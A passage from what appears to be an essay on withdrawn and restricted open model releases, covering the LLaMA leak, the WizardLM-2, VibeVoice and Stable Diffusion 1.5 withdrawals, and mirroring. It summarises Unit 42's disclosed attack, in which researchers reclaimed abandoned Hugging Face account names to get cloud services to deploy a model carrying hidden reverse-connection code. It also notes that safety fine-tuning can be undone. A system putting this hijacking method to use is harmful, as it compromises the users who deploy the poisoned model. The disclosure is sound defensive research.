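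The licenses were becoming stricter. Hugging Face promoted a family of licenses called OpenRAIL, which forbid uses such as predicting criminality or making undisclosed fake images of real people. Gorwa and Veale cite figures showing that the share of the hub's model repositories using these licenses rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% by the end of January 2023. Under the new policy, Hugging Face could remove a model for breaking any clause in these licenses, including clauses its own staff would not have written.

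### Xi's voice and Biden's

In 2023 Hugging Face used such a clause to remove a model that could make China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. Its staff cited a ban by the developers of the underlying voice software on using it for "religious and political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a Hugging Face co-founder also said the company's terms forbade impersonating people without their consent. Hugging Face removed a second model named after Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi.

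Both reasons applied equally to Joe Biden, then US president, but 404 Media found that Hugging Face still hosted models that did essentially the same thing with his voice. The written rule therefore doesn't explain the difference in treatment.

One innocent explanation is that the company acted only on models that somebody reported. Hugging Face had received a request about one of the Xi models on 22 August 2023, and perhaps nobody had complained about Biden's. A less innocent explanation is that it hoped to please the Chinese government, which had blocked the site in China. The public evidence is too limited to tell which is right. Hugging Face published the August request with parts blacked out, so outsiders could not tell whether it came from an official, the software's developers or an ordinary user. It published no request for the Winnie the Pooh model.

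GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, handled a similar demand differently. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice, saying they broke Chinese law. GitHub published the full letter, so readers could at least see who had asked and why. It apparently refused to remove the programs worldwide, as many remained accessible from Europe. Hugging Face faced the question of real people's likenesses again in 2025, when users re-uploaded models that Civitai had banned.

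Gorwa and Veale think the Xi model could be used for legitimate satire, which human rights law would protect in many countries. By enforcing whatever a license contained, Hugging Face had let the developers of one software component decide what political speech its users could make. When it blocked GPT-4chan, the company had at least relied on its own judgment about harm.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

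The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, universities and advocacy groups, also issued recommendations in 2021 on how researchers, their managers and conferences should consider the consequences of AI research before publication. In 2023 it published *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which covers the release of models rather than papers. Developers use a website to select one of three capability levels and one of four release types, and receive a list of recommended practices drawn from 22 guidelines.

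The top level is "frontier", meaning general-purpose models that significantly advance on the current state of the art. The guidance provides no list for developers of frontier models with open weights. It recommends that a developer "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" and consider open availability only after establishing confidence in its risk management. Open release may become viable later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated". The Partnership doesn't define adequate safeguards or name anyone who would judge them.

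All 22 guidelines apply to frontier models with restricted access, so the guidance for those models best shows what a developer should do in the meantime. A developer should publish its testing plans before development, let outside experts test the model and try to provoke harmful behavior, report serious incidents, and decide in advance when it would suspend or retire the model. For open models below the frontier, the main advice is to test before release whether someone could remove the safeguards by further training, and to publish the results along with the model's main ingredients and limits.

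Little here would have applied to Kilcher, since the research category excludes small individual projects. In 2024 the Partnership on AI extended its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) to people who adapt open models and to the hubs that host them. It advised hubs to set up structured reporting forms and interpret licenses consistently, perhaps by listing in advance which licenses they would enforce. That would have helped in the Xi case. It also suggested that hubs might review some models' documentation before publication, but warned that this could turn a neutral host into a publisher. It added that developers and hubs should have policies for recalling a model, but acknowledged that a developer cannot in effect shut down systems that others have built from released weights.

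Many organizations helped write the guidance, but that does not mean they adopted it. The Partnership on AI consulted people from more than 40 institutions and named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, but it stated that the text should not be read as the view of any contributor or organization. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta and a signatory of the letter against Kilcher, publicly praised the guidance without committing Meta to follow it.

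There has been little sign of formal adoption since. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an international directory where users can submit their experience, still had no use cases for the guidance in June 2026. This is weak evidence, because a company can follow the guidance without reporting it there. But unless a developer commits publicly to the guidance, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has followed it or hold it to the guidance when it releases a model.

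## Meta's LLaMA, 2023: access for researchers only, and a leak

By the time the Partnership on AI advised starting with restricted access, several developers had tried sharing weights only with researchers who applied, under a license that limited their use. Meta's LLaMA language models, announced in February 2023, became the best-known example because people Meta hadn't approved were sharing the files within about a week. Meta got some copies removed in March. In July it published a successor, Llama 2, which nearly anyone could use, including businesses.

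### Two licenses and who could enforce them

Developers can gate a model to control who gets its files, and license it to set terms for the people who have them. BigScience used only a license for BLOOM, its 2022 language model. Anyone could download BLOOM and even build a business on it, but the license prohibited a list of uses, such as giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on the model or a derivative had to impose the same list on the next user. In comments to the US government, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explained that safety concerns had led developers to publish weights under "Responsible AI Licenses", citing BigScience's license of May 2022 (CDT, 2024).

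Meta restricted access to LLaMA with both an application process and a license. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would consider applications case by case from academics, people at government and civil society organizations, and industry research laboratories. The license allowed only noncommercial use, mainly research. Meta's stated purpose was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

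Normally only the party that grants a license can sue somebody for breaking it. A person defamed with BLOOM's help could sue for defamation but could not enforce BigScience's terms. BigScience had little means of finding out how people used the model in private, so in practice enforcement fell largely to hubs, which could remove derivatives that broke the terms.

Meta was better placed, since it had lawyers and knew who its applicants were. It could hold them to the terms they had agreed to, but it had no contract with someone who got the files from a stranger. To act against that person, Meta would need a right in the weights themselves, and it claimed copyright.

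### From the application form to a torrent

Meta trained LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being a tenth of the size, and could run on a single graphics processor. This helped researchers with little hardware, but it also let people run a leaked copy at home.

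Meta announced the models on 24 February. In the first days of March, a 4chan member posted a torrent of them on the site, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that somebody then mocked the application process by proposing to add the torrent links to LLaMA's GitHub page. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

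A developer known as shawwn told The Verge on 6 March that he had downloaded his unofficial copy of the models "from Facebook, actually", rather than from the torrent. His GitHub project, llama-dl, helped other people download them.

Meta's removal requests to Hugging Face came first, by about 8 March. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced that Meta wanted a user's demo page taken down. osanseviero asked both sides to reply in public "for accountability and transparency". The announcement linked to a discussion on another page, but a visitor found the link dead. Vice attributed a notice with almost the same wording to GitHub, apparently by mistake.

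On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice against llama-dl through a company called OpSec Online. The notice listed one address, but OpSec added that it had looked at a sample of the project's forks, which are copies that other users make within GitHub, and believed that all or most of them infringed in the same way. Because OpSec stated this and the project had more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories by the next day. A host that tracks which repositories were copied from which can therefore take down copies that a notice doesn't list.

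### What a copyright notice can do

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a person whose files are removed object by sending a counter notice. GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the files unless the copyright owner sues first, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. The objector must give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. A hobbyist who objected to Meta's notice would have risked a lawsuit from one of the world's largest companies.

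The torrent had no single host for Meta to notify. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system behind it, cuts files into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece also sends it to others. The link is a short line of text that identifies the files by a hash, which the user's software uses to find people who have the pieces. Meta could ask a website to delete the link, or ask an internet provider to warn a subscriber, but the remaining users would go on sharing the files. A matching hash showed that a copy was identical to the first upload, but it couldn't show that the upload was Meta's original.

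Whether copyright protects weights at all is also doubtful. US copyright covers original expression by a human author. A program calculates the weights, and they serve to make a machine work, which suggests that they are not such expression. A developer could reply that the weights reflect its staff's choices of training data and settings, much as an anthology reflects its editor's choices, though the staff do not choose the individual numbers. If a court rejected Meta's copyright claim, the license would still bind the applicants who had accepted it, but people who got LLaMA from the torrent could ignore it.

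Meta had trained LLaMA partly on books, academic papers and other people's code. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relayed a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect its model while arguing against similar claims by others. The two positions make Meta look opportunistic, but they are compatible, since a court could find it lawful to train on a book but unlawful to copy the resulting weights.

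None of these doubts gave GitHub much reason to risk its protection from liability by ignoring the notice.

### Alpaca and the other derivatives

On 13 March, 17 days after Meta's announcement, Stanford researchers presented a chatbot called Alpaca. One of them was Percy Liang, who had helped organize the letter condemning GPT-4chan. They had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Alpaca* that the chatbot cost less than $600 to reproduce and, in a preliminary evaluation, behaved much like one of OpenAI's hosted models. Other groups followed quickly. By 19 April Willison (2023) was trying out LLaVA, a model that could discuss pictures and was built on Vicuna, a derivative of LLaMA.

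Stanford took down its public Alpaca demo on 21 March, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Taori and colleagues cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said the demo had mostly achieved its purpose of publicizing the research. But the training examples and fine-tuning code could still be downloaded, as AI Business' *That Was Fast* noted, so anyone who had the leaked 7-billion-parameter model could recreate Alpaca.

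Stanford withheld one component of Alpaca, its weights, while it discussed them with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vicuna's developers avoided distributing Meta's files by releasing only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, so a user had to have LLaMA already. Both groups were still trying to respect Meta's access restrictions, which anyone with a torrent program could get around.

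### How available LLaMA remained

LLaMA stayed in circulation after the takedown notices, and in June two US senators described it as available to anyone, anywhere in the world. But the notices made it harder to get, because they removed hundreds of convenient GitHub pages. A newcomer now had to find a torrent first shared on 4chan and decide whether to trust it. Nobody has published download counts from before and after the notices, so it's unclear how many people this deterred.

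Software support for LLaMA grew despite the takedown notices. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. It contained none of Meta's weights, so a notice about the weights gave GitHub no reason to remove it, and programmers could keep improving it even though they were not allowed to distribute the model.

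The notices may have had more effect on companies. A business that sells a product has customers and investors and is easy to find and sue, so it would be taking a serious legal risk by using a model it couldn't openly admit to using. Some developers behaved as though the leaked files were of no use to them. The company Together ran a project called RedPajama, which rebuilt LLaMA's training dataset to train new open models. All that work would have made less sense if companies had felt free to use the leaked weights.

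Demand after Meta permitted commercial use supports this explanation. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported over 150,000 download requests in about a week, compared with just over 100,000 for the first LLaMA in nearly five months. By late September, tens of thousands of entrepreneurs and startups were using Llama 2, according to Meta figures cited by CDT. But Llama 2 was also a newer model and easier to get, which would have attracted users anyway. The figures also don't separate the effect of the notices from that of the license, which had barred commercial use of LLaMA since February. The notices probably mattered mainly as a sign that Meta would defend its terms.

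### The senators' letter

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and said Meta appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment. They said LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be from someone's son and begging for money, while ChatGPT refused the same request. They also acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from controlling the field.

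The senators gave Meta until 15 June to answer nine questions. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the model since. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on its own servers. This was probably the hardest question for Meta, because much of the research on bias and toxicity that it wanted to encourage only requires prompting a model and studying the answers. Researchers who wanted to retrain LLaMA or examine its weights would have needed more, but Meta could have given the files to that smaller group.

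The senators had little evidence of harm. They mentioned people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and otherwise described what spammers and criminals might do. Vipul Ved Prakash, Together's chief executive, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper tools. He had worked on anti-spam systems, but his company built open models, so he had an interest in the outcome.

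Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that releasing LLaMA did not pose an unacceptable marginal risk. The model was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models, and not dramatically larger than GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had already published. His comparison relies heavily on parameter counts, though, and the LLaMA paper's main finding was that a small model trained on more text can beat a much larger one. Manning also noted that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model, called Falcon. Falcon's release is a good reason to doubt that withholding LLaMA would have made much difference by June, but it is less relevant to Meta's decision in February, before Falcon was available.

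Meta's public response was brief. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting. Fortune (2023) had already reported in March that the leak would not make Meta give up open research. Later in June, VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use.

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the senators' letter. It was free for research and most commercial use. The main exception, Robison (2023) reported in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, was that companies with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask Meta for a license. Meta could therefore withhold the model from its largest competitors. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported that other users still had to accept a policy against uses such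 as breaking the law or harassing, misleading or defrauding people.

Meta also did more safety work than the senators had found in the first release. Meta (2023) said in *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* that its staff and outside testers had tried to provoke harmful answers from the chat versions, and that it had used the results in further training. It also published a guide for developers and an account of the model's known problems. This work would help a company that wanted a well-behaved chatbot, but it offered less protection against people who meant harm, because Meta also published the base model without this safety training, and users could fine-tune the chat versions to undo it.

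Meta argued that openness was safer because thousands of outsiders could find problems and help fix them. It later pulled back from publishing the weights of its newest models, but in 2026 it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026) welcomed that license as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licenses.

### Did the gate fail?

The access restrictions almost immediately failed to keep the weights from people who might misuse them. A leak was likely with so many applicants. If each approved researcher had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% with 1,000 researchers (1 − 0.999^1000) and over 99% with 5,000. Meta announced how many requests it had received for the first LLaMA but not how many it had granted. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told senators in September 2023 that Meta had "kind of vetted" the people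 who could download it. Better vetting would have lowered the risk from each researcher, but one careless or resentful researcher could still have leaked the files.

The argument for limiting LLaMA to researchers is that it delayed commercial use for nearly five months. Researchers could study the model in that time, while companies mostly waited or built on something else. Meta could also watch what people did with the leaked model before it decided how to release Llama 2. However, there is no sign that Meta planned the delay for this purpose. Joelle Pineau, its head of AI research, said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023) that Meta began every AI project intending to open-source all its parts, though it was sometimes unable to. By her account, the restriction looks more like a compromise than a period of testing.

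It also delayed the wrong people, if the aim was to prevent misuse. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Stanford held back Alpaca's weights and businesses with something to lose stayed away, but a fraudster working under a false name had no reason to show such restraint. The license and the notices gave Meta some control over who could openly profit from its model, but much less over who could misuse it.

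## Models withdrawn by their own developers: WizardLM-2, VibeVoice and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta could object to people sharing LLaMA because it had never given them permission. A developer that publishes a model under an open license and then regrets it has weaker grounds to object, since the license lets anyone who downloaded the files share them. Microsoft withdrew two such models, the language model WizardLM-2 in 2024 and the speech generator VibeVoice in 2025, and users reposted both almost immediately. Runway, which makes image and video software, deleted its pages for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, nearly two years after publishing it. By then many programs fetched files from those pages, and some stopped working.

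### The test that Microsoft's researchers missed

On Monday 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. The team, which posts on Hugging Face as WizardLM, claimed that human judges in its own comparison rated the models very close to a recent version of GPT-4. It published the weights of the largest model (8x22B) and the smallest (7B) under Apache 2.0, a permissive software license. The middle model, with 70 billion parameters, was to follow within days under Meta's more restrictive Llama 2 license.

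The team took the weights down a few hours later. It apologized on Hugging Face, explaining that it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process well. It had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. The team said it was completing the test quickly and would republish the model as soon as possible.

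Microsoft's rule was stricter than the apology suggests. Slashdot quoted a report by The Information, in which a Microsoft employee said that the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every AI model before publication. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. It could refuse a release, unlike the review board that Liang and colleagues had proposed in 2022, which could only advise developers. But the researchers evidently uploaded the files without the board's approval. A technical lock on the company's Hugging Face account that only the board could open would have prevented the mistake.

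Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because a test was missing, not because of a bad result, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. The marginal risk may have been small, because the largest model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had already published. Anyone who wanted an open model of that size to write abuse could start with Mixtral. But fine-tuning can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests or more capable of causing harm, and the test was meant to check for this.

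The team also withdrew its older models, so people who relied on them lost the official copies because of a mistake with a new model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced that all the WizardLM models and datasets had become private, on both the team's account and Microsoft's. People had been downloading the models more than 100,000 times a month in total, and he warned that some demos would fail. He was still trying to reach the team and Microsoft to find a solution.

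### Where the copies went

Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the hours before Microsoft deleted it, then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported this the following week and concluded that nobody could effectively remove the model from the internet anymore. Microsoft declined to comment.

At least one business, OctoAI, also kept offering WizardLM-2. It ran open models on its own servers for customers, and had set up the largest version almost as fast as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b* describes how the company kept the model available as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and published its own toxicity test. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, so its test is a poor substitute for Microsoft's. But its customers could use the model without finding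 a mirror or owning a powerful computer.

Other users made the smallest version easier to run at home. One of them, ukung, uploaded at least nine compressed variants of WizardLM-2 7B to Hugging Face. Protect AI, a company that checks model files for malicious code, listed each as "Never scanned". Users could not check these variants against the original's hash either.

The older models were harder to find. On 26 April, ethanc8 (2024) posted a list of copies, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, which included several of WizardMath, a series of models for mathematics. ethanc8 had not verified that the copies were identical to the originals and told readers to use them with caution. ethanc8 also asked anyone who still had a deleted model on a hard disk, and enough bandwidth, to upload it.

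The promised new release had not appeared by about February 2025. The team cited WizardLM-2 in July 2024 when it announced a paper on its training method, but did not mention republishing the model in its posts up to that February. Some of the older models did return, and the WizardLM Team's page later listed ten, including one for writing code. But WizardLM-2's users had no safer replacement of the kind the UK AI Security Institute recommends, and the untested files from April remained the only version of the model.

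The team could fully withdraw only the 70-billion-parameter model. It had announced that model but not uploaded it, so outsiders could not have copied it.

### Why the permission outlasts the page

A copyright license permits things that the law otherwise reserves for the owner, such as copying and distributing a work. Apache 2.0 and the MIT License let anyone with a copy do these things for almost any purpose, as long as they keep the license text and the copyright notices. A developer that deletes its page for a model stops distributing the model, but people who already have copies keep their permission. Because that permission covers redistribution, someone who downloads the files from a mirror a year later has it too.

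Apache 2.0 grants rights under a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" license. The MIT License contains neither word, which leaves a developer a little room to argue that it can revoke the license. Lawyers generally expect that argument to fail against people who have relied on the license. The developer can put stricter terms on its next version, but not on the version it has already released.

Microsoft might have argued that its researchers had no authority to publish WizardLM-2 without the board's approval, so the license never took effect. That argument would have been hard to win against people who found the files on Microsoft's official account and had every reason to think the release was genuine. The doubt about whether copyright covers weights would not have helped Microsoft either, because people need no permission to share files that copyright doesn't cover.

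Hugging Face could have removed the WizardLM-2 mirrors under its own terms, as it had blocked GPT-4chan, regardless of what the license allowed. A developer is therefore more likely to get copies of an openly licensed model removed by asking the host than by sending a copyright notice. Permission to copy a model is also no defense for someone who uses it to commit fraud, which matters more for a program that imitates voices, such as VibeVoice.

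### VibeVoice and the return of its code

VibeVoice turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft published it under the MIT License on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, after removing the code from GitHub, Microsoft explained that it had found "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the code because responsible use of AI was one of its guiding principles.

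Microsoft didn't say what those instances were. They most likely involved impersonation, because VibeVoice can copy a voice from a recording and the company later took measures against deepfakes, but outsiders can't judge how serious or frequent the misuse was. Microsoft first wrote that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident" about it, which left open the possibility of restoring it, but it later said only that it had removed the code.

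A group of users had made a backup by then. The update log in their repository, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), dates the backup to 4 September, after Microsoft removed the original, and records the next day that Microsoft's page was back without its code. The group kept developing the program and added fine-tuning, which they call "incredibly powerful" in their documentation and recommend for adapting the model to a new language or voice. Voice copying may have been what worried Microsoft, and the program most users could now find was better at it than the one Microsoft had withdrawn.

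Microsoft had also left part of the release in place. Its Hugging Face page for the weights of a smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was still online in 2026. Removing the code might have stopped many people from running these weights if nobody had saved it, but anyone could combine them with the backup of the code on GitHub.

Users themselves circulated a larger version, with about 7 billion parameters. The page for one copy on Hugging Face opens with thanks to another user for the upload it duplicates. It also reproduces Microsoft's original documentation, including a promise that the team will update "this repository" if it hears of undesired behavior. Microsoft cannot update a page that belongs to someone else, so the promise does not hold for this copy.

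Microsoft restricted the choice of voices in its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, which it published on 3 December 2025. The model comes with a fixed selection of voices that Microsoft has already converted into numbers. Users can't simply supply a recording of someone they know, and have to contact the team if they want a custom voice. Microsoft cited the risk of deepfakes and speed as reasons. By mid-December the selection also included voices in nine other languages and eleven distinct styles of English. The restriction is more promising than the withdrawal in September because Microsoft built it in before anyone had a copy, though a skilled user may still find a way to convert other voices. It doesn't restrict use of the older model. The community repository added support for the new model a day after its release.

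### How likely is at least one mirror?

Only one person has to publish a copy for everyone else to have access again. Suppose that *n* people hold a copy when the official page disappears, and that each of them republishes it with probability *p*. As with a leak among LLaMA's approved researchers, the chance of at least one mirror is one minus the chance that all of them, deciding independently, keep their copies private:

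1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each person who has a copy of a model independently has a 1% chance of re-uploading it, the chance of at least one mirror is 18% with 20 holders, passes 50% at 69, and reaches 99.3% with 500. A developer that notices its mistake after a handful of downloads may be able to withdraw the model before anyone mirrors it, but a popular model reaches 500 people very quickly. Nobody has published how many people downloaded WizardLM-2 in the few hours it was online.

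Real people do not decide independently, and some are more likely to republish than others. The table compares the simple model with two cases that break its assumptions. In the first, something that affects everyone, perhaps a legal threat, stops all republishing half the time. The other half of the time, each person republishes with probability 2%, so the average is still 1%. In the second, one holder is a habitual archivist who republishes with probability 90%.

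| People holding a copy | Everyone independent, at 1% | Everyone at 0% or everyone at 2%, with equal chance | One archivist at 90%, the rest at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 17% | 92% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50% | 99.9% |

A deterrent that all holders share lowers the chance of a mirror most when many people hold a copy. With 500 holders it halves the chance, because extra holders don't make a mirror more likely if the same worry stops them all. Meta's notices over LLaMA may have had some of this effect on companies. An open license has the opposite effect because it removes one worry for every holder. So does publicity, and ethanc8's appeal for uploads probably made every holder who read it more likely to upload a copy.

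Archivists matter most when few people hold a copy. The Hugging Face account *backups* collects copies of other developers' models, including a component of VibeVoice and a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On its profile, the user who maintains it asks Hugging Face not to delete the account and argues that the copies shouldn't take up additional space because of how the site stores files. The same user also updated a separate page with the 7-billion-parameter VibeVoice model. When a developer is rushing to withdraw a model, whether an archivist has seen it may matter more than how many times it has been downloaded. Civitai's users organized archiving on a larger scale in 2025.

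People may also decide not to mirror a model because someone else already has. This reduces the number of mirrors but hardly affects the chance that at least one exists, since that reason doesn't apply until the first mirror is up.

Mirrors may depend on each other. If one user copies another's upload of VibeVoice, as happened with the larger version, the second copy will contain any fault or hidden change in the first, so a match between the two shows only that they have a common source. Hugging Face can also remove twenty mirrors on its site with one decision. The formula gives the chance that somebody republishes a model, but not how long the mirror will last or whether a newcomer should trust it.

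### Stability AI tries to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway and Stability AI were disputing who could withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 within days of its release. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich had developed the image generator, and Stability AI had paid for the computing. In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling the release a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property.

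Hugging Face left the model up while it waited for a formal legal request. Staff member julien-c marked the page as having disputed rights and asked both companies to reply in public. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach, cited the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the takedown request.

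The episode was over within days. A comment signed 21 October on Wikipedia's *Talk:Stable Diffusion* appears to quote Valenzuela's reply, and by 28 October Current Analysis' *Stability AI Raises $1 Billion and the Ire of Competitors* (2022) had reported both the request and its withdrawal.

Users in the thread noticed that the request might have failed anyway because of the license. One of them quoted its grant of rights, which is perpetual and irrevocable, like the one in Apache 2.0, and covers distributing both the model and its derivatives. But a license to build on a model doesn't oblige the builder to share the result, so the same user went too far in concluding that nobody could ever steal a derivative. Stability AI could have had a case if version 1.5 had been its own unpublished work. The license settled the dispute only because Runway had the right to publish the model.

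The public warning also gave people a reason to download the files quickly. One user said in the thread that they were downloading them while reading the argument, so the request increased *n* in the formula.

### What broke when Runway deleted its pages

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 29 August 2024. It called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway may also have been responding to concerns about child abuse imagery. The Stanford researcher David Thiel, who had reported such images in LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, wanted developers to withdraw models that could still produce them. Stanford had identified this older, lightly filtered version as the most popular model for generating explicit images.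 Runway did not mention any of this, and the timing alone can't show which reason was decisive.

Runway's deleted *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had 11,200 likes and 214 entries in its community section. Many programs contained the page's address and failed the next time they tried to download from it.

The errors caused by the missing repository could be confusing. In a log from one public demo on Hugging Face, a message that the repository could not be found was followed by advice to check the login and then by "Invalid username or password," although nothing was wrong with the password. Another user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought the missing page was a problem with the license agreement and asked Hugging Face to reset their access. Someone replied that the page no longer existed and gave the address of a mirror.

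Even people who already had all the weights they needed could have trouble loading them. Hobbyists had made many derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and often shared each one as a single file. That file contains the weights, but Diffusers, a widely used library for running image generators, also needs a description of how the model's parts fit together, which it took from Runway's repository. dn6 explained on 30 August that loading would still work for anyone whose computer had kept a copy of the repository from an earlier session, but everyone else had to point the library to a different address.

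The repair usually meant changing one line, but somebody had to do it in each program. In *Change model repo id*, hysts, a Hugging Face staff member, replaced Runway's address by hand in the code of a demo. If nobody maintained a program anymore, its users needed enough skill to find the line themselves. Students had the same problem after Stability AI's page for the basic version of Stable Diffusion 2 disappeared. In *Repository Not Found for url*, on a course forum, xzhang14 described a food inspection exercise that failed because it tried to download that model.

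Most of the repaired programs could use a mirror under the account name "stable-diffusion-v1-5". The account has a single member, who last changed the main model's files on 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway's deletion. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* reproduces the mirror's notice that it has no connection with Runway. By November 2025 at the latest, the account's own page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, listed 2.36 million downloads in a month for the main model and 476,000 for a companion model that fills in missing parts of a picture. These figures count downloads rather than people, and an automated program can download the same model many times. Still, there was heavy demand for a three-year-old model more than a year after its developer had stopped offering it. There is no comparable figure for Runway's page just before the deletion, so it's unclear how much the deletion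 reduced use.

A second archive comes from Comfy-Org, the group behind a popular program for generating images. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes the model as several generations out of date and says the group preserves it for purposes such as testing old models. It also says that one of the archive's files has the same hash as Runway's original. Anyone who saved that hash before the deletion can check this.

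The deletion came very late for Thiel's purpose. People making abusive images could keep using the copies they had, and newcomers could soon download the model from a mirror. Runway may have discouraged some companies from building new products on the model, which would be a benefit. The deletion more visibly affected students, hobbyists and programmers, whose software failed without warning. Runway could have avoided much of this by announcing a date in advance and leaving the small configuration files online after removing the weights.

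### A stranger can take over an old name

Users who find a model's page missing at least know that something is wrong. Deleting the developer's whole account can be worse, as Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated. Programs identify a model on Hugging Face by its account name and model name. After a developer deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Every program that still contained the address would then fetch the new files.

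Unit 42 tried this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It searched their catalogs for models whose developers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts, and found several that customers could still deploy. For each service, it took over one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with hidden code that opened a connection back to its own computers. When it deployed the model, the code ran and gave the researchers control of the environment around it. On Google's service, that environment was an isolated container with limited access to anything else. Unit 42 removed the hidden code after each test. It also found thousands of GitHub projects, some of them well known, that referred to names a stranger could claim.

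The risk is harder to notice if a developer moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and their makers see no reason to update them. Once somebody registers the old account name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and programs receive the uploaded files instead, without any interruption for users.

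Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalog every day for models whose developers have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. That protects users of Vertex AI, but Unit 42 wrote that the underlying problem remained for anyone who fetches a model by name alone. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but did not report a fix by either.

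Programmers can protect themselves by adding a version identifier to the address, so that their software accepts only the exact version they tested. They can also keep a checked copy on their own servers, which would also have kept their software working after Runway's deletion. For a developer that wants to withdraw a model, the simplest precaution is to delete the model and keep the account. Nobody else can then take the name, so the old address can lead to an error message or a warning, but not to someone else's files.

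## Civitai, 2025: a platform bans models of real people and users archive them

In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, banned all models made to depict real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, and by mid-July users had reuploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Unlike Microsoft and Runway, which had withdrawn their own models, Civitai was removing its users' work, which many of them wanted to keep. The people depicted had the most at stake. Nearly all of them were women, and apparently none had consented.

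### What the models do

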